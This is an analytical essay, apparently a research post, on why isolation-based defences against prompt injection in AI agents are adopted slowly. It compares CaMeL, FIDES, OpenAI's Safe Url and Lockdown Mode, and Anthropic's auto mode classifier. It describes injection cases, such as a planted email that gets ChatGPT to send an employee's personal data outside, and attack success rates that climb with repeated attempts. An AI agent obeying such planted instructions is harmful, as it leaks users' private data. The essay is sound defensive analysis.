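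Like isolation, Safe Url aims to limit the damage after an attack has fooled the model. OpenAI argues that filters in front of an agent don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie. Unlike isolation, Safe Url lets the planner read anything and checks information on its way out. It requires no labels from developers and interrupts the user only when information is about to leave.

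OpenAI also offers a stricter Lockdown Mode, which switches off certain tools and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages. It isn't an isolation-based design, because the same model can still read untrusted text and plan actions. OpenAI says the mode is for people and organisations that face advanced threats and is "not necessary for most users". The company extended it to personal and self-serve business accounts in June 2026 but kept it optional (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users*).

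One would expect that pattern if a company judged its ordinary defences good enough. But that judgement already takes into account the drawbacks of stronger defences. Lockdown Mode removes features that many people want, so OpenAI might recommend it more widely if users gave up less. We can't tell from a statement that most users don't need a defence how much its inconvenience influenced the decision.

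Anthropic spent several months testing whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission requests. Few participants in its experiment refused a dangerous command, so a classifier can meet that standard and still miss many attacks. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic calls it a middle ground between manual review and no guardrails. If a company currently relies on inattentive human review, auto mode may leave it little reason to wait for CaMeL's guarantees.

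Other evidence suggests that whether a defense is "good enough" depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in agentic coding, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The model is older than those in current products. Still, an agent that encounters one planted instruction a year faces a much lower risk than one that reads thousands of public bug reports, where an attacker can keep rewording a submission until it works.

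OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025) two months after it launched its Atlas browser and researchers showed that a few words in a Google document could manipulate its agent. Keeping the browser on sale suggests that OpenAI finds the remaining risk acceptable, but that is an inference from its behaviour. The company also calls deterministic security guarantees "challenging", according to the news site The Decoder. This suggests a different reason for limited adoption, which is doubt about whether strict protection is feasible.

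Some practitioners reject Anthropic's approach without turning to CaMeL or FIDES. Willison (2026) discusses a case in which auto mode let an attack start a malicious process, then blocked the agent's attempt to stop it. He agrees with the security researcher Johann Rehberger that people should run unattended coding agents in a sandbox, restrict network access and keep passwords and keys out of reach. These measures require configuration, but not labeling every email or rewriting the planner. For a coding agent that needs only one folder and a few websites, they may prevent the worst outcomes with much less overhead. They help an email assistant less, because it needs to read private messages and send email, and an attacker would exploit both abilities.

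### Agents that need to follow what they find

Christodorescu and colleagues think the difficulty lies partly in what people want agents to do. An agent asked to summarise a GitLab issue may discover that the issue depends on another one and summarise both. The user would probably welcome this, even though text from a web page changed what the agent did. Tool descriptions, Anthropic's Skills and add-ons for the agent OpenClaw also give an agent instructions that the user didn't write.

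They compare this to web pages that load scripts from other companies. A browser usually knows the address each script came from and can restrict what the script does. Agents often can't reliably tell where an instruction came from, and they have no dependable way to limit its effects. The labels in CaMeL and FIDES supply part of the missing information, but they can't show whether the user would want the agent to follow an outsider's instruction. The system therefore has to refuse or ask the user.

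OpenAI describes an attack that depended on an open-ended request. The user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about hiring a new employee. A planted email presented submitting the employee's name and address to an outside system as another step in that process. The attack worked half the time in testing. A planner that fixed its steps in advance would have resisted the planted step, but it also couldn't have followed any legitimate sources the emails mentioned.

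OpenAI now advises people to give agents explicit instructions instead of asking them to review their emails and do whatever is needed. Isolation would make such narrow requests compulsory. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. They propose designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and they think the added security justifies this limit. A company automating its invoices can accept the limit more easily than one selling a general assistant.

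The released products partly fit this pattern. Microsoft demonstrates FIDES on agents with a set job, such as sorting bug reports. Google's general browsing agent borrows the idea of a shielded model but leaves the planner unshielded. Parker doesn't say why, but an agent that can't read a shop's page would have trouble choosing a T-shirt. With a gating function, Google also doesn't have to label millions of websites, so it may have chosen this design as much to reduce policy work as to handle open-ended tasks.

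Copilot CLI is harder to reconcile with this explanation because it is a general coding agent with experimental support for labels. It can support them because FIDES lets the planner read untrusted text and then restricts what it does next, and because Copilot CLI enforces policies for only some tools. A general agent can therefore adopt part of an isolation-based design. Users would probably notice the poor fit between the agent and the design as extra approvals rather than as tasks the agent can't attempt.

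### Questions that could separate the explanations

Asking developers to name their biggest obstacle would not reliably identify it, because people describe the same problem differently. In the invoice example, a developer who used the blocking policy might answer "reliability", one who spent a week connecting the purchasing records might answer "cost", and one who gave up and allowed every payment might say the model's own training was good enough.

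A survey could ask whether a team had tried an isolated agent, which policy it used, and what happened to the blocked calls. It could then ask whether free tokens, ready-made policies, a better completion rate, or proof that the defence withstands an attacker who knows how it works would have changed the team's decision about adopting the agent. Teams that never considered isolation need a separate category, because they would be guessing about a design they hadn't used.

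Companies with usage data could investigate what limits adoption without surveying developers. If developers try FIDES in its dry-run mode and never switch on enforcement, the companies could check the logs to see whether false alarms remained common. If developers stop before labelling any tools, setup work is a more likely cause. If they enforce policies for fixed jobs but not for general assistants with equally good labels, the policies' poor fit with general assistants would explain the difference better than overhead.
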